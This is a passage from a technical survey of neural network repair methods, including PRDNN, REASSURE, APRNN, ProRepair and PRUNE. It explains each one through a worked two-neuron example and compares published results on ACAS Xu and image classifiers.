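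Arachne, CARE, NNrepair and VeRe choose and check their repairs on examples, so Ma and colleagues class all four as unable to guarantee repair for a region of inputs. If 10,000 new inputs drawn at random all pass, the failure rate is probably below 0.03%, but a continuous region could still contain infinitely many failures.

### nRepair and its constant neurons

nRepair combines fault localisation with a verifier to obtain such a guarantee. As *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* describes it, the method works as follows:

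1. Run the verifier DeepPoly on the input region. If it proves the property, leave the network alone there.
2. Otherwise split the region in half and repeat, until the verifier can't usefully handle a smaller piece.
3. In each remaining piece, find one counterexample and select the neuron whose output has the largest gradient with respect to the violation.
4. Set that neuron's output to a constant, slightly changed from its value on the counterexample in the direction that reduces the violation.
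5. Run the verifier on the piece again, and adjust further neurons if the proof fails.

The paper often refers to tuning weights, but its algorithm leaves the weights unchanged and replaces the outputs of selected neurons with constants. At run time, a gate checks which piece an input belongs to and applies the constants for that piece.

In the two-neuron network, splitting the input interval once gives [1, 1.5], which already meets the specification, and [1.5, 2], which doesn't. The counterexample is x = 2, where h2 outputs 1 and has the larger gradient, 2. With the step size of 0.35 that the paper uses for ACAS Xu, the new constant is 1 − 0.35 × 2 = 0.3. The output on [1.5, 2] becomes x − 0.6, which ranges from 0.9 to 1.4, so this piece now meets the specification.

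But the original output fell across this interval, and the new one rises, because h2 no longer responds to the input. The output also jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 at x = 1.5, where the gate switches.

On the 36 ACAS Xu tasks, nRepair set about three of each network's 300 neurons to constant values for each piece of the region. Its 98.46% success rate is the average share of pieces repaired per task. In four tasks, it left at least one piece unrepaired, so those networks had no guarantee over the whole region.

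The repaired networks kept the original advisory on 97.51% of sampled inputs. These samples came from the region the property covers and included only inputs on which the original network satisfied the property. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues sampled inputs uniformly and found a median of 87.6%.

The gates are essential for image classifiers. Applying one piece's changes to all inputs left the largest MNIST network with only 65.5% of its original accuracy and the largest CIFAR-10 network with 60.4%. Storing a separate version for each piece made the repaired ACAS Xu systems up to about 20 times as large as the original networks.

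### DeepProv: changing activations during use

In *DeepProv*, Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) also change neuron outputs instead of weights, but they aim for higher accuracy under attack and offer no proof. Their system records which neurons respond to ordinary and adversarial inputs, and how strongly. It represents each run as a graph and trains a second neural network to tell the two kinds of graph apart. An explanation method then identifies the neurons that matter most to that distinction.

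DeepProv switches off neurons that respond only under attack and moves other suspect neurons towards their typical values on ordinary inputs. Moving them all the way to those values worked best. DeepProv keeps a change only if it raises accuracy under attack by more than it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Changing a single layer raised accuracy under attack by about 55% on average. Changing all layers of an MNIST network raised accuracy under the fast gradient sign method attack from 5.89% to 73.1%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 97.70% to 97.11%. On ResNet18, accuracy under the same attack rose from 11.08% to 64.72%, and ordinary accuracy fell from 87.94% to 84.46%. The ResNet18 result relies on a detector that selects which inputs the changes apply to.

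A repair guided by one attack doesn't reliably protect against another. The MNIST repair just described also raised accuracy under PGD, a stronger gradient attack, from 3.5% to 73.84%, but it raised accuracy under an attack called Square by only about two percentage points. A repair guided by a different attack, APGD-DLR, left accuracy under the fast gradient sign method at 9.16%.

Ben Hmida and colleagues' figures do not consistently support their claim that most of the benefit comes from early layers. Changing only the first layer of ResNet18 added about three points under attack by the fast gradient sign method, while changing only the fifth of its seven layers added 47. On fairness, they showed that neurons in an income-prediction network respond differently to men's and women's records, but they did not repair the network.

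### Shapley values and gradient-free search

Sun and colleagues' tool, SHARPEN, uses Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a result among its contributors. The calculation starts with the neurons at their values on a normal input and changes them one at a time to their values on a failing input. A neuron's Shapley value is the change in output from changing that neuron, averaged over all possible orders.

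In the two-neuron network, moving from x = 1 to x = 2 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The change in h1 contributes +1 and the change in h2 contributes −2, so h2 is responsible for the fall. The order in which the neurons are changed makes no difference here, but in a deep network it usually does, and there are far too many orders to check. SHARPEN uses Deep SHAP, which approximates the Shapley values in a single backward pass.

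The tool first ranks layers, then neurons within the worst layers. It uses CMA-ES to find new weights. CMA-ES samples many combinations of changes from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks the results and shifts the distribution towards the best ones. The distribution also reflects which changes work well together. The objective combines the violation, the loss of accuracy, the distance from normal activations and the size of the change. CMA-ES needs only the value of this objective, not its gradient.

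The table gives relative changes, with backdoor figures averaged over three kinds of attack.

| Fault | Network | Fall in attack success or unfairness | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoor | VGG13 | 98.7% | −1.0% |
| Backdoor | ResNet18 | 99.97% | +4.7% |
| Backdoor | VGG16 | 91.9% | −5.3% |
| Adversarial inputs | VGG13 | 95.0% | −0.7% |
| Adversarial inputs | ResNet18 | 99.8% | −0.4% |
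| Unfairness | Two networks for personal records | 78.1% | −1.8% |

The comparisons with other tools need some caution. One entry lists a 19.86% rise in accuracy for a competitor that started at 86.89%, which would take it above 100%. The results also all come from SHARPEN's developers, unlike the independent test by You and colleagues.

Sun and colleagues tested whether localisation matters by running the same search on randomly chosen neurons. For a backdoor in VGG13, this reduced the attack's success rate by 0.5%, compared with 99.1% for the top-ranked neurons. In an income-prediction network, it reduced racial unfairness by 36%, compared with 91% for the top-ranked neurons. Choosing the right neurons was therefore decisive for the backdoor but mattered less for unfairness, which more of the network's neurons can evidently influence.

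However, the backdoor result depends on unusually good information, because SHARPEN finds the likely faults by comparing the attacked network with the same network before the attack. An engineer who still had the clean network could use it instead.

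## What is gained by changing the network's architecture?

Changing the architecture can turn repair into a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with many thousands of unknowns. It can also confine a repair to the part of the input space where the fault occurs. However, the repaired network is larger, and it may no longer be an ordinary ReLU network.

In an ordinary network, each parameter before the last layer affects the values that neurons pass on and also helps determine which inputs make those neurons active. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this coupling, and it is an obstacle to repair. In the two-neuron network, lowering the bias of h2 by 0.2 changes that neuron to ReLU(x − 1.2). The output is then x up to 1.2 and 2.4 − x from there to 2, so y(2) is 0.4 and the specification holds. But the bend in the graph has moved from x = 1 to x = 1.2, and h2 is now inactive on inputs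 between 1 and 1.2, where it was active before.

The right change is hard to calculate when the borders move. If the bias falls by t, the output at x = 1.1 is 0.9 + 2t until t reaches 0.1. Then h2 switches off, and the output stays at 1.1 however much further the bias falls. A formula for the output in terms of t therefore needs a separate piece for each activation pattern. In a deep network, changing one early weight can switch many later neurons on or off, so the number of pieces soon becomes unmanageable.

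### PRDNN: one channel for activation, another for values

PRDNN, the method of Sotoudeh and Thakur, gives the two jobs to two copies of the network. The repaired network processes an input as follows:

1. It passes the input through the activation channel, an exact copy of the original network, and records which neurons are active.
2. It passes the same input through the value channel. Each neuron there copies its incoming value if its counterpart in the activation channel is active, and outputs zero otherwise.
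3. It returns the output of the value channel.

Before repair, both channels have the same parameters and the output matches the original network's. The repair then changes only the value channel, so every input keeps its activation pattern.

In the split version of the two-neuron network, lowering the bias of h2 by 0.2 in the value channel gives y = 2.4 − x throughout (1, 2]. At x = 1.1, h2 receives −0.1. An ordinary ReLU would replace this negative value with 0, but the value channel copies it because h2 is still active in the activation channel, so the output is 1.3. The graph now has a jump at x = 1, where h2 is inactive and the output is 1, because the output just to the right is close to 1.4.

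The split makes the output at any fixed input a linear function of the changes to one layer of the value channel. If Δ is the list of changes and J is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to them, then

> N′(x; Δ) = N(x) + J·Δ

In an ordinary network this formula is only an approximation for small changes, but in the split network it is exact for changes of any size. A requirement on the output at x therefore becomes a set of linear inequalities in Δ, and a linear program finds the smallest Δ, in the L1 or L∞ norm, that satisfies them.

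For the two-neuron network, let a1 and a2 be the changes to the weights into h1 and h2, and c1 and c2 the changes to their biases. For x above 1, the output is

> y = 2 − x + a1·x + c1 − 2·(a2·x + c2)

At x = 2 the specification requires 2·a1 + c1 − 4·a2 − 2·c2 ≥ 0.4. The coefficient of a2 is the largest in magnitude, so the smallest L1 repair changes only a2, setting it to −0.1. The weight into h2 becomes 0.9 and the output on (1, 2] becomes 2 − 0.8x. If only the bias of h2 may change, the program returns the reduction of 0.2 used above.

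The method also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh, because the value channel replaces the curve with its tangent line at the activation channel's input, and this line is also affine. If the linear program has no solution, no change to the value channel's weights in the layer being repaired can meet the requirements. PRDNN is therefore complete for changes to a single layer, but not for changes to several layers, because unknown weights then multiply one another.

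### From points to polytopes

The formula above repairs a finite list of points. Region repair also relies on the fact that changing the value channel does not move the linear regions. PRDNN can therefore compute the linear regions once, list the corners of every piece that lies in the input set, and require an allowed output at each corner. Because the repaired network is affine on each piece, correct outputs at the corners guarantee correct outputs throughout the piece. This step requires piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU.

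A corner on the border between two regions needs a separate constraint for each region, because the repaired network may approach different values from the two sides. For a specification on [0.5, 1.5], the two-neuron network would have four constraints, with one at 0.5, two at 1 (one from each side), and one at 1.5.

The number of regions limits the method. Sotoudeh and Thakur expect this number to grow roughly as mⁿ for a polytope of dimension n and a network of m neurons. Their tool for computing regions handles lines in large networks and planes in networks the size of ACAS Xu's, but not the five-dimensional sets in the ACAS Xu properties.

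### PRDNN on photographs, foggy digits and ACAS Xu

The photograph experiment used SqueezeNet, cut down to nine classes, and up to 752 photographs of the kind that classifiers tend to get wrong. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried to repair each of ten layers separately. With up to 400 photographs, every layer had a repair that corrected all of them. With all 752, seven layers had such a repair. The solver proved that none existed for two others and ran out of time on the last.

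With all 752 photographs, repairing the best layer produced a drawdown of 5.3 percentage points, compared with 15.4 and 13.4 for two settings of fine-tuning. Sotoudeh and Thakur attribute the lower drawdown to the guarantee of a minimal repair. But the worst layer's repair, also minimal for that layer, had a drawdown of 58.8 points, so the choice of layer evidently mattered more than minimality. They identified the best layer by measuring drawdown on the same photographs that supply the reported figure. Repairing that layer took eight and a half minutes, but trying all ten layers in sequence took more than four hours, longer than either fine-tuning run.

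In the fog experiment, PRDNN repaired whole lines of images between clear digits and their foggy versions. For 100 lines, the linear program included constraints for 16,024 corners. Fine-tuning used the same number of points, sampled randomly from the lines.

| Method | Drawdown (points) | Generalization (points) | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRDNN, second layer | 2.4 | 42.9 | 11 minutes |
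| PRDNN, third layer | 5.9 | 46.0 | 18 seconds |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 31.4 | 37.7 | 3 seconds |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 3.2 | 60.0 | 2 seconds |

When well tuned, fine-tuning corrected more unseen foggy digits than PRDNN did, with similar drawdown and in far less time. PRDNN's advantages here are that it proves the repair holds for all points on the 100 lines and has no learning rate to tune. With 50 lines, fine-tuning at the higher learning rate left the network less accurate on foggy digits than it was before.

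The ACAS Xu experiment concerned property 8, which allows either of two advisories. Sotoudeh and Thakur replaced its five-dimensional input set with ten randomly chosen planes that contained violations. A linear program can't express "one or the other", so at each corner they required whichever of the two advisories the original network ranked higher. Meeting this requirement at the corners of a region guarantees the property in its interior only if the same advisory is required at every corner. If the network ranks the first advisory highest at one corner and the second highest at another, it can still rank a third, forbidden advisory highest halfway between them.

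PRDNN repaired all ten planes in 21 seconds by changing the last layer, after finding that no other layer had a repair. It kept all 5,466 previously correct test points correct and fixed 5,176 of 5,466 counterexamples elsewhere in the input set. The network still broke property 8 on the remaining 290. Yang and colleagues' retraining method was much slower on this property but covered the whole five-dimensional input set.

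### REASSURE: a patch for one linear region

A change to one layer of PRDNN's value channel can still affect outputs everywhere. Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, avoids this by leaving the original network unchanged and adding the output of a second, small network to its output. REASSURE first finds the linear region that contains a faulty input. It then solves a linear program for an affine function p(x) = cx + d that moves every output for the region into the allowed set, while keeping the largest value of |p| on the region as small as possible.

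Added on its own, p would change outputs across the whole input space. REASSURE therefore builds a support network that switches it off outside the region. For each face of the region, let z be positive on the inner side, zero on the face and negative beyond it. The building block is

> s(z) = ReLU(γz + 1) − ReLU(γz)

which is 1 when z is zero or more and falls to 0 at z = −1/γ. A larger γ makes the fall steeper. For a region with k faces, the support network is

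> g(x) = ReLU(s(z₁) + … + s(z_k) − k + 1)

Inside the region every s is 1, so g is 1. If even one s is 0, g is 0. The last formula joins the two parts:

> h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K)

K is at least as large as |p| everywhere in the input domain. Inside the region, K·g and K cancel, so h is ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p), which equals p. Where g is 0, both ReLUs receive inputs of zero or less, so h is 0. The repaired network outputs N(x) + h(x).

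For the two-neuron network, the region is [1, 2] and a suitable patch is p(x) = 0.4(x − 1), which makes the repaired output 1.6 − 0.6x on that region. The domain ends at 2, so only the face x = 1 matters. With γ = 10, g falls to 0 at x = 0.9, but h is already 0 for every x below 1. The table compares this patch with the two versions of the bias repair.

| x | Original | Bias of h2 lowered, ordinary network | Bias of h2 lowered, split network | Patch |
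| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All three repairs meet the specification, and the largest change in output is 0.4 in each. No repair could make this smaller, because y(2) has to rise by 0.4. Of the three, the patch changes the outputs near x = 1 the least.

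However, this patch isn't the linear program's only optimal solution. The constant p(x) = 0.4 also meets the specification with a largest change of 0.4, so the solver might return it instead. That patch would add 0.4 at x = 1 and fade to zero at x = 0.9, which would raise the output at x = 0.95 from 0.95 to 1.15.

When two faulty regions share a border, adding their patches would apply both corrections at the border. REASSURE avoids this by applying the first region's patch to both regions together, then adding the difference between the two patches on the second region.

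### What the theorems about REASSURE require

Fu and Li prove that REASSURE is sound and complete and that its repairs are minimal and local. Each result has conditions that affect how an engineer can use it.

The soundness theorem assumes that the input set is a union of linear regions and that the allowed outputs form a convex polytope. "Strong right must win" meets the output condition, but the outputs allowed by "either of two advisories may win" are not convex, so a repair for property 8 would again require choosing one of the two advisories.

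By the locality theorem, there is a number Γ such that, whenever γ ≥ Γ, regions that don't touch the patched region keep exactly the same outputs. Outputs in regions that do touch it may change near the border, but any of these regions that met the specification before still meet it. An engineer can therefore add patches one after another without undoing earlier ones. The proof shows that Γ exists without giving its value, and Fu and Li leave finding a bound to future work. The patched region is correct for any positive γ, but the guarantees about other regions depend on γ being large enough.

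Adding parts to the network makes repair complete, meaning that a solution always exists, because on any one region the patch can cancel the network's affine function and replace it with a fixed allowed output. PRDNN, by contrast, found no repair in most layers of the ACAS Xu network.

The minimality theorem again requires a large enough γ. It compares REASSURE only with repaired networks that are linear on the patched region. A repaired network that is nonlinear there might require a smaller change.

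Fu and Li also prove that the running time grows polynomially with the size of the network and the number of faulty regions. They rewrite the linear program to avoid listing a region's corners, which can be exponentially many. This is why REASSURE can patch a region in the 784-dimensional space of digit images. But a specification such as "every image within 0.03 of this one" may cover an enormous number of linear regions, and REASSURE must find and patch each faulty one. The polynomial bound doesn't help if the number of faulty regions is exponential.

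### REASSURE against PRDNN

Fu and Li tested area repair on HorizontalCAS, which has three inputs instead of ACAS Xu's five. The specification required "strong right" when a nearby intruder approaches from the left, and one network violated it in 87 linear regions. To check for side effects, they used the mirror-image rule for intruders from the right, which the network satisfied in 79 regions, and counted how many of those regions violated the rule after each repair.

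| After repairing all 87 regions | Accuracy (97.9% before) | Correct regions broken | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REASSURE | 97.8% | 0% | 2.5 seconds |
| PRDNN, first hidden layer | 85.6% | 0% | 26 seconds |
| PRDNN, last layer | 70.5% | 66% | 26 seconds |

PRDNN spent nearly all of its time listing corners. Its first-layer repair broke no correct regions in the end, but it broke 8% of them when repairing only 20 or 50 faulty regions. Accuracy was measured on the training data because no test data were available.

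On MNIST digits, REASSURE raised test accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0% by repairing 100 misclassified images, while PRDNN lowered it to 96.1%. The 100 images came from the 10,000-image test set, so correcting them accounts for REASSURE's entire gain. The results for 10, 20 and 50 images fit the same calculation. The patches had no measurable net effect on accuracy for the other test images, perhaps because a linear region in a space of 784 dimensions can be so small that no other test image falls inside it.

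The same locality helps in the watermark experiment, which aims to change the network's outputs on secret inputs and nowhere else. REASSURE removed all 100 watermarks and kept accuracy at 96.8%, whereas the minimal weight changes by Goldberger and colleagues had reduced accuracy to about 5%.

For large networks, Fu and Li attach the patch to an intermediate layer instead of the input. The patch then applies to all inputs that produce similar values at that layer, so it may correct more unseen faults, but it is no longer local in the input space. Repairing AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, on 50 photographs this way lowered its accuracy from 83.1% to 81.3%, while PRDNN's repair lowered it to 68.9%.

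### Self-correcting output layers

*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) adds a layer after the output that checks each answer and changes it if it breaks a rule. The rules are safe-ordering constraints, which pair a condition on the input with a requirement on the order of the scores. For example, "clear of conflict" must not come first when an intruder is straight ahead. Nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties have this form, while property 1 limits the value of a score.

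For each input, the layer works out which rules apply. If the network's scores already satisfy those rules, the layer leaves them unchanged. Otherwise it reorders the scores to satisfy the rules, keeping as much of the original order as it can. If the applicable rules contradict one another, the layer returns a special symbol instead of an answer, and Leino and colleagues require that it do so only in that case.

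The layer provably keeps the network's first choice whenever at least one allowed order puts that choice first. This protects accuracy, because the layer overrides a correct first choice only when the correct label itself breaks the rules. In that case, the layer enforces the rules even though the answer becomes wrong.

The guarantee covers every input and requires neither a verifier nor a list of linear regions. The added time depends on the rules and the number of classes, but not on the size of the network. It was between 0.26 and 0.82 milliseconds in tests on ACAS Xu, CIFAR-100 photographs and a collision-detection dataset. Satisfying arbitrary ordering constraints is NP-complete, but Leino and colleagues expected slow cases to be rare, based on tests with randomly generated constraints.

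However, the layer has no information about the right answer beyond what the rules contain. When property 3 rules out "clear of conflict", the smallest change to the order puts the network's second choice first. That choice can be the wrong turn, just as the nearest allowed output can be. Leino and colleagues accept this and leave the choice among safe answers to training. Because the layer is differentiable, an engineer can train the network with it attached.

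### PatchPro: training patches until a proof succeeds

REASSURE computes its patches with a linear program that handles one linear region at a time. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presents PatchPro, which instead trains its patches and assigns each one to a neighbourhood of inputs. PatchPro starts from a radius r and pairs that each consist of an ordinary input and an adversarial example. Each neighbourhood contains every input within r of one of the ordinary inputs.

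PatchPro trains each module in turn. If the training procedure doesn't report a neighbourhood as repaired, PatchPro cuts the unsolved pieces in half and tries again with the halves. To choose where to cut, it multiplies the piece's width in each input coordinate by the gradient of the loss in that coordinate, and splits the coordinate with the highest product. For example, it would split a coordinate of width 0.5 and gradient 1 (product 0.5) before one of width 0.1 and gradient 3 (product 0.3). Splitting makes proofs easier because bounds on a network's outputs are tighter over small sets. nRepair used partitions earlier for the same reason.

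PatchPro avoids listing linear regions, but unlike REASSURE, it is not complete. It stops after a fixed number of rounds, and if any neighbourhood remains unsolved, it returns the network without a guarantee.

### PRUNE: patches that introduce errors

*PRUNE* reverses the aim of repair by treating data deletion as the task of making a network mislabel the deleted example. People may have a legal right to have their data deleted, and a company that trained a network on the data then has to remove its influence. *PRUNE* uses REASSURE's construction to build a patch that gives the linear region containing the example a randomly chosen wrong label, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

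Its first theorem states that the prediction changes for the deleted example and for no other training example. But the linear program imposes the wrong label on the entire region, so any other training example in that region would also get the wrong label. The theorem therefore holds only if the region contains no other training examples, which is likely in a high-dimensional space but not certain.

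To delete many examples at once, *PRUNE* groups similar examples, computes one affine patch for the centre of each group, and checks which other members that patch also mislabels. Each mislabelled member gets its own support network, and the rest go into the next round, until the share of mislabelled examples reaches a chosen target. After 300 deletions from an MNIST classifier, accuracy on the deleted examples fell by 98 percentage points, with no change in test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by about 90 points on the deleted examples and 3 points on the test set.

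It is doubtful that this counts as forgetting. When the MNIST network was retrained from scratch without the 300 examples, its accuracy on them fell by only 1.33 points, because it could still recognise ordinary digits. *PRUNE* argues that an outsider therefore cannot check whether examples were really deleted, but can easily see a wrong answer. However, a network that has never seen an example would usually label it correctly, so the error shows that someone added a patch, not that the data's influence is gone. The original weights remain inside the patched network, and anyone who can open the file can remove the patch.

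The privacy test has the same weakness. A membership inference attack uses a network's outputs to infer whether an example was in its training data. On MNIST, such an attack identified 92.9% of 100 examples before *PRUNE* and 1% afterwards, compared with 83% after retraining. The attack relies on the outputs that the patches change, so the weights may still hold traces of the examples even when the attack fails.

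*PRUNE* can also remove a whole class, using a verifier to widen the patched regions. On MNIST, test accuracy fell from 97.4% to 17.1% on the removed digit and from 98.1% to 96.9% on the other digits. On a dataset of human movements, test accuracy on the remaining classes fell more, by 5.8 points. The method doesn't yet handle text.

### The price in size, continuity and compatibility

PRDNN doubles a network's parameter count however many faults it repairs, while REASSURE adds parameters for each region it patches. On a HorizontalCAS network of about 3,000 parameters, REASSURE added an average of 66 per region after Fu and Li removed redundant faces, or roughly 5,700 for all 87 patches. PRDNN would add about 3,000 to the same network, so its repair is smaller when more than about 45 regions need patching.

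For large images, patches that start at the input need far more parameters than patches that start at an intermediate layer. The AlexNet patches, which started at an intermediate layer, added about 500,000 parameters. Fu and Li put this at 0.1% of what starting at the input would have needed, which implies about 500 million parameters, more than eight times as many as AlexNet has.

The loss of continuity matters most when small measurement errors are common. In the split two-neuron network, readings of 0.999 and 1.001 give outputs of about 1 and 1.4. The output of an ordinary ReLU network can change quickly but never jumps. REASSURE also keeps the output continuous, but a large γ can make it change almost as abruptly as in the split network. With the constant patch and γ = 10, the output of the two-neuron network rises from 0.9 to 1.4 between x = 0.9 and x = 1. With γ = 1,000, it rises almost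 as much within a thousandth of a unit. The locality theorem requires a large γ, so an engineer may have to accept steep slopes around a patch to keep the patch's effects contained.

PRDNN's jumps also make its networks hard to use with existing tools. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave converting a split network back into a standard one to future work. An exact conversion is impossible wherever the repair has created a jump, because ReLU networks compute only continuous functions. A verifier built for ReLU networks therefore can't check the repaired network without an extension that handles the two channels. Such a verifier can analyse REASSURE's result, which is still a ReLU network, although each patch adds neurons. A self-correcting layer needs no verification for the rules it enforces, but a tool that checks any other property has to model the layer's reordering. APRNN, the method of Tao and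 colleagues, avoids these conversions by keeping the original layers and activation functions.

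## Can whole input regions be repaired without changing the architecture?

Engineers can repair a network over whole input regions without changing its architecture, but only with a method that can predict the repaired network's outputs between the inputs it checks. PRDNN and REASSURE make this easier by adding parts to the network that leave its original linear regions in place. Without such parts, the borders between linear regions can move during the repair. APRNN keeps these borders out of the input region it repairs. ProRepair lets them move and verifies the result. The later method PREPARED calculates bounds that hold wherever the borders move.

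### Why checking the corners is enough

Suppose that a network is affine on the interval [1, 2]. Every x in the interval is a weighted average of the two ends, x = (1 − λ)·1 + λ·2, for some λ between 0 and 1. Affine functions preserve weighted averages, so

> N(x) = (1 − λ)·N(1) + λ·N(2)

If both end outputs are at least 0.4, every weighted average of them is too. The same argument works in any number of dimensions, because every point of a bounded polytope is a weighted average of its corners. It also works for any convex set of allowed outputs, because a convex set contains every weighted average of its members. Sotoudeh and Thakur rely on this fact for PRDNN's region repair.

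In the two-neuron network, a change to the output layer can't move the fold at x = 1, so the network stays affine on [1, 2]. Let d1, d2 and d3 be the changes to the output weights on h1 and h2 and to the output bias. The repair with the smallest largest change is the solution of a linear program:

> Minimise t, subject to:
> d1, d2 and d3 all lie between −t and t
> at x = 1: 1 + d1 + d3 ≥ 0.4
> at x = 2: 2·d1 + d2 + d3 ≥ 0.4

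The original network already meets the condition at x = 1. At x = 2, the three changes can add at most 4t to the output, so t must be at least 0.1. Raising each parameter by 0.1 gives output weights of 1.1 and −1.9 and a bias of 0.1.

| x | Original output | Output after the linear program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 |

Gradient training changed the same three parameters but overshot to 0.6 at x = 2, whereas the linear program stops exactly at the bound.

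### How APRNN removes folds from a region

The corner argument fails when the region contains a fold. Under a different rule, y ≤ 0.6 on [0.5, 1.5], the original two-neuron network passes at both corners, where the output is 0.5, but the output peaks at 1 between them. Tao and colleagues give a similar example with three hidden neurons and an upper limit of 0.4 on the interval from 1.5 to 3. Repairing only the ends brought the outputs there to 0.35 and 0.4, but the output at x = 2 was 0.532.

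APRNN first changes the parameters so that the region contains no fold, then repairs the corners:

1. Choose a reference point for each region and record which neurons are active on it.
2. Require every neuron to be in the same state at every corner as it is on the reference point. For an active neuron this means an incoming value of zero or more, and for an inactive one a value below zero.
3. Solve a linear program for a small change to the parameters that meets these conditions. In a deep network, do this for one group of layers after another.
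4. Solve another linear program that keeps the conditions and also requires an allowed output at each corner.

If a neuron is active at every corner, it is active throughout the region, because its incoming value at any point is a weighted average of its values at the corners, which are all zero or more. Applying this layer by layer shows that the whole network is affine on the region, so if its outputs are correct at the corners, they are correct throughout the region.

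Each linear program may change the weights of only one layer, along with the biases of that layer and all later ones, which avoids products of unknown weights. Successive programs can work on different layers, so the finished repair may change weights in several. Each program keeps both the outputs at the corners close to the original network's outputs and the parameters close to their values when that program began.

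The choice of reference point can greatly affect the repair. For the rule y ≤ 0.6 on [0.5, 1.5], suppose step 3 may change only the bias of h2, and step 4 only the output layer. With 0.5 as the reference point, h2 must be inactive up to 1.5, so its bias falls from −1 to just below −1.5. The output on the region is then x, which still breaks the rule, and the smallest repair lowers the output weight on h1 and the output bias by 0.36 each. With 1.5 as the reference point, h2 must be active from 0.5 upwards, so its bias rises to −0.5. The output on the region becomes 1 − x, which meets the rule with no further change.

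| x | Original | Reference point 0.5 | Reference point 1.5 | Region first cut at x = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.04 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.08 | −1 | −0.6 |

Both repairs destroy the tent shape on the region, but the repair in the last column keeps it. If the region is first cut at the fold, the network is already affine on each piece, and lowering the weight on h1 and the output bias by 0.2 each is enough. However, this requires knowing where to cut. For the ACAS Xu networks, APRNN's users divide the input set by hand into more than 500 pieces before the repair begins.

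Tao and colleagues prove that any network APRNN returns meets its specification. However, APRNN excludes repairs that give different corners of a region different activation patterns, so a good repair may exist even when its linear program has no solution. This restriction makes the method fast, since finding the best change to even one layer of a ReLU network is NP-hard.

APRNN also handles curved activation functions that have straight parts. Hardswish, for example, is zero below −3, equals its input above 3 and curves in between. APRNN requires every incoming value at the corners to lie in one of the straight parts. Tao and colleagues report repairing image classifiers as large as ResNet152.

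### The number of corners

A box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, so the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network give 32, sixteen inputs give 65,536, and the 784 pixels of a digit image give about 10²³⁶. APRNN's running time is polynomial in the number of corners, which doubles with every dimension, and each corner adds conditions for every neuron the repair might switch. When Ma and colleagues applied APRNN to a single region with 16 dimensions, the linear program had more than a billion coefficients and took over 10,000 seconds and 200 gigabytes of memory to solve.

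The tests of APRNN used robustness properties in which only some of an image's pixels vary. On a digit classifier with fewer than ten varying pixels, APRNN lowered accuracy by at most 1.28 percentage points. With 16, the worst loss was 20.13 points, and two of the 20 repairs failed, one because the linear program had no solution and the other because memory ran out. On a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, APRNN reached its limit with fewer varying pixels, and with fewer still when one repair had to cover several regions. The table shows how many of 20 attempts succeeded.

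| Regions repaired together | 5 varying pixels | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ma and colleagues' ProRepair succeeded in all of these attempts. Perturbing a few chosen pixels is also a much weaker threat than the usual robustness property covers. That property lets every pixel vary, so APRNN can't repair it on images.

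### ProRepair: moving the features instead of the classifier

Methods that calculate a repair with a linear program usually change the last few layers, because changes there switch the fewest neurons on or off. Ma and colleagues argue that this is the wrong place. They divide a network into a feature extractor, which contains most of the layers, and a classifier, which contains the last few and takes the extractor's output numbers, called features, as its input. Changing the classifier also changes the answers for other inputs whose features were already good. Their method, ProRepair, keeps the classifier unchanged and trains the extractor to send the faulty input to features that the classifier already handles correctly.

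To correct a list of faulty inputs, it works as follows:

1. For each faulty input, draw a small box around its current features, extending a distance r in every direction.
2. Use a verifier to calculate a lower bound on how well the classifier's outputs meet each requirement throughout the box. If every bound is zero or more, every set of features in the box gives an allowed output, and the search for a box ends.
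3. Otherwise, move the centre to the corner of the box where the bounds for the unmet requirements are most favourable, and return to step 2.
4. Train the extractor to reduce the distance between each input's features and the centre of its safe box. Stop when all the inputs give allowed outputs.

In the two-neuron network, the hidden layer can serve as the extractor and the output layer as the classifier. At x = 2 the features (h1, h2) are (2, 1), and the output is 2 − 2·1 = 0. With r = 0.1, the lowest output in the first box is 1.9 − 2·1.1 = −0.3, so the box isn't safe. The output rises with h1 and falls with h2, so the centre moves to (2.1, 0.9), (2.2, 0.8) and then (2.3, 0.7). The lowest output in the last box is 2.2 − 2·0.8 = 0.6, which is above the required 0.4.

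Training then adjusts the hidden layer so that x = 2 produces features closer to (2.3, 0.7). By the halfway point, plain gradient descent has raised the weight and bias into h1 to 1.06 and 0.03 and lowered those into h2 to 0.94 and −1.03. The features are now (2.15, 0.85) and the output is 0.45, so training stops. The outputs at x = 0 and x = 1 are now 0.03 and 1.09, which are closer to their original values of 0 and 1 than they were after the output-layer repair.

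A theorem guarantees that training can stop once the features are within a straight-line distance r of the centre. None of them can then differ from the centre by more than r in any one coordinate, so they lie inside the box, where the verifier has already shown that every output is allowed. In the example, the output became acceptable earlier, at a distance of about 0.21, because safe features also exist outside the box.

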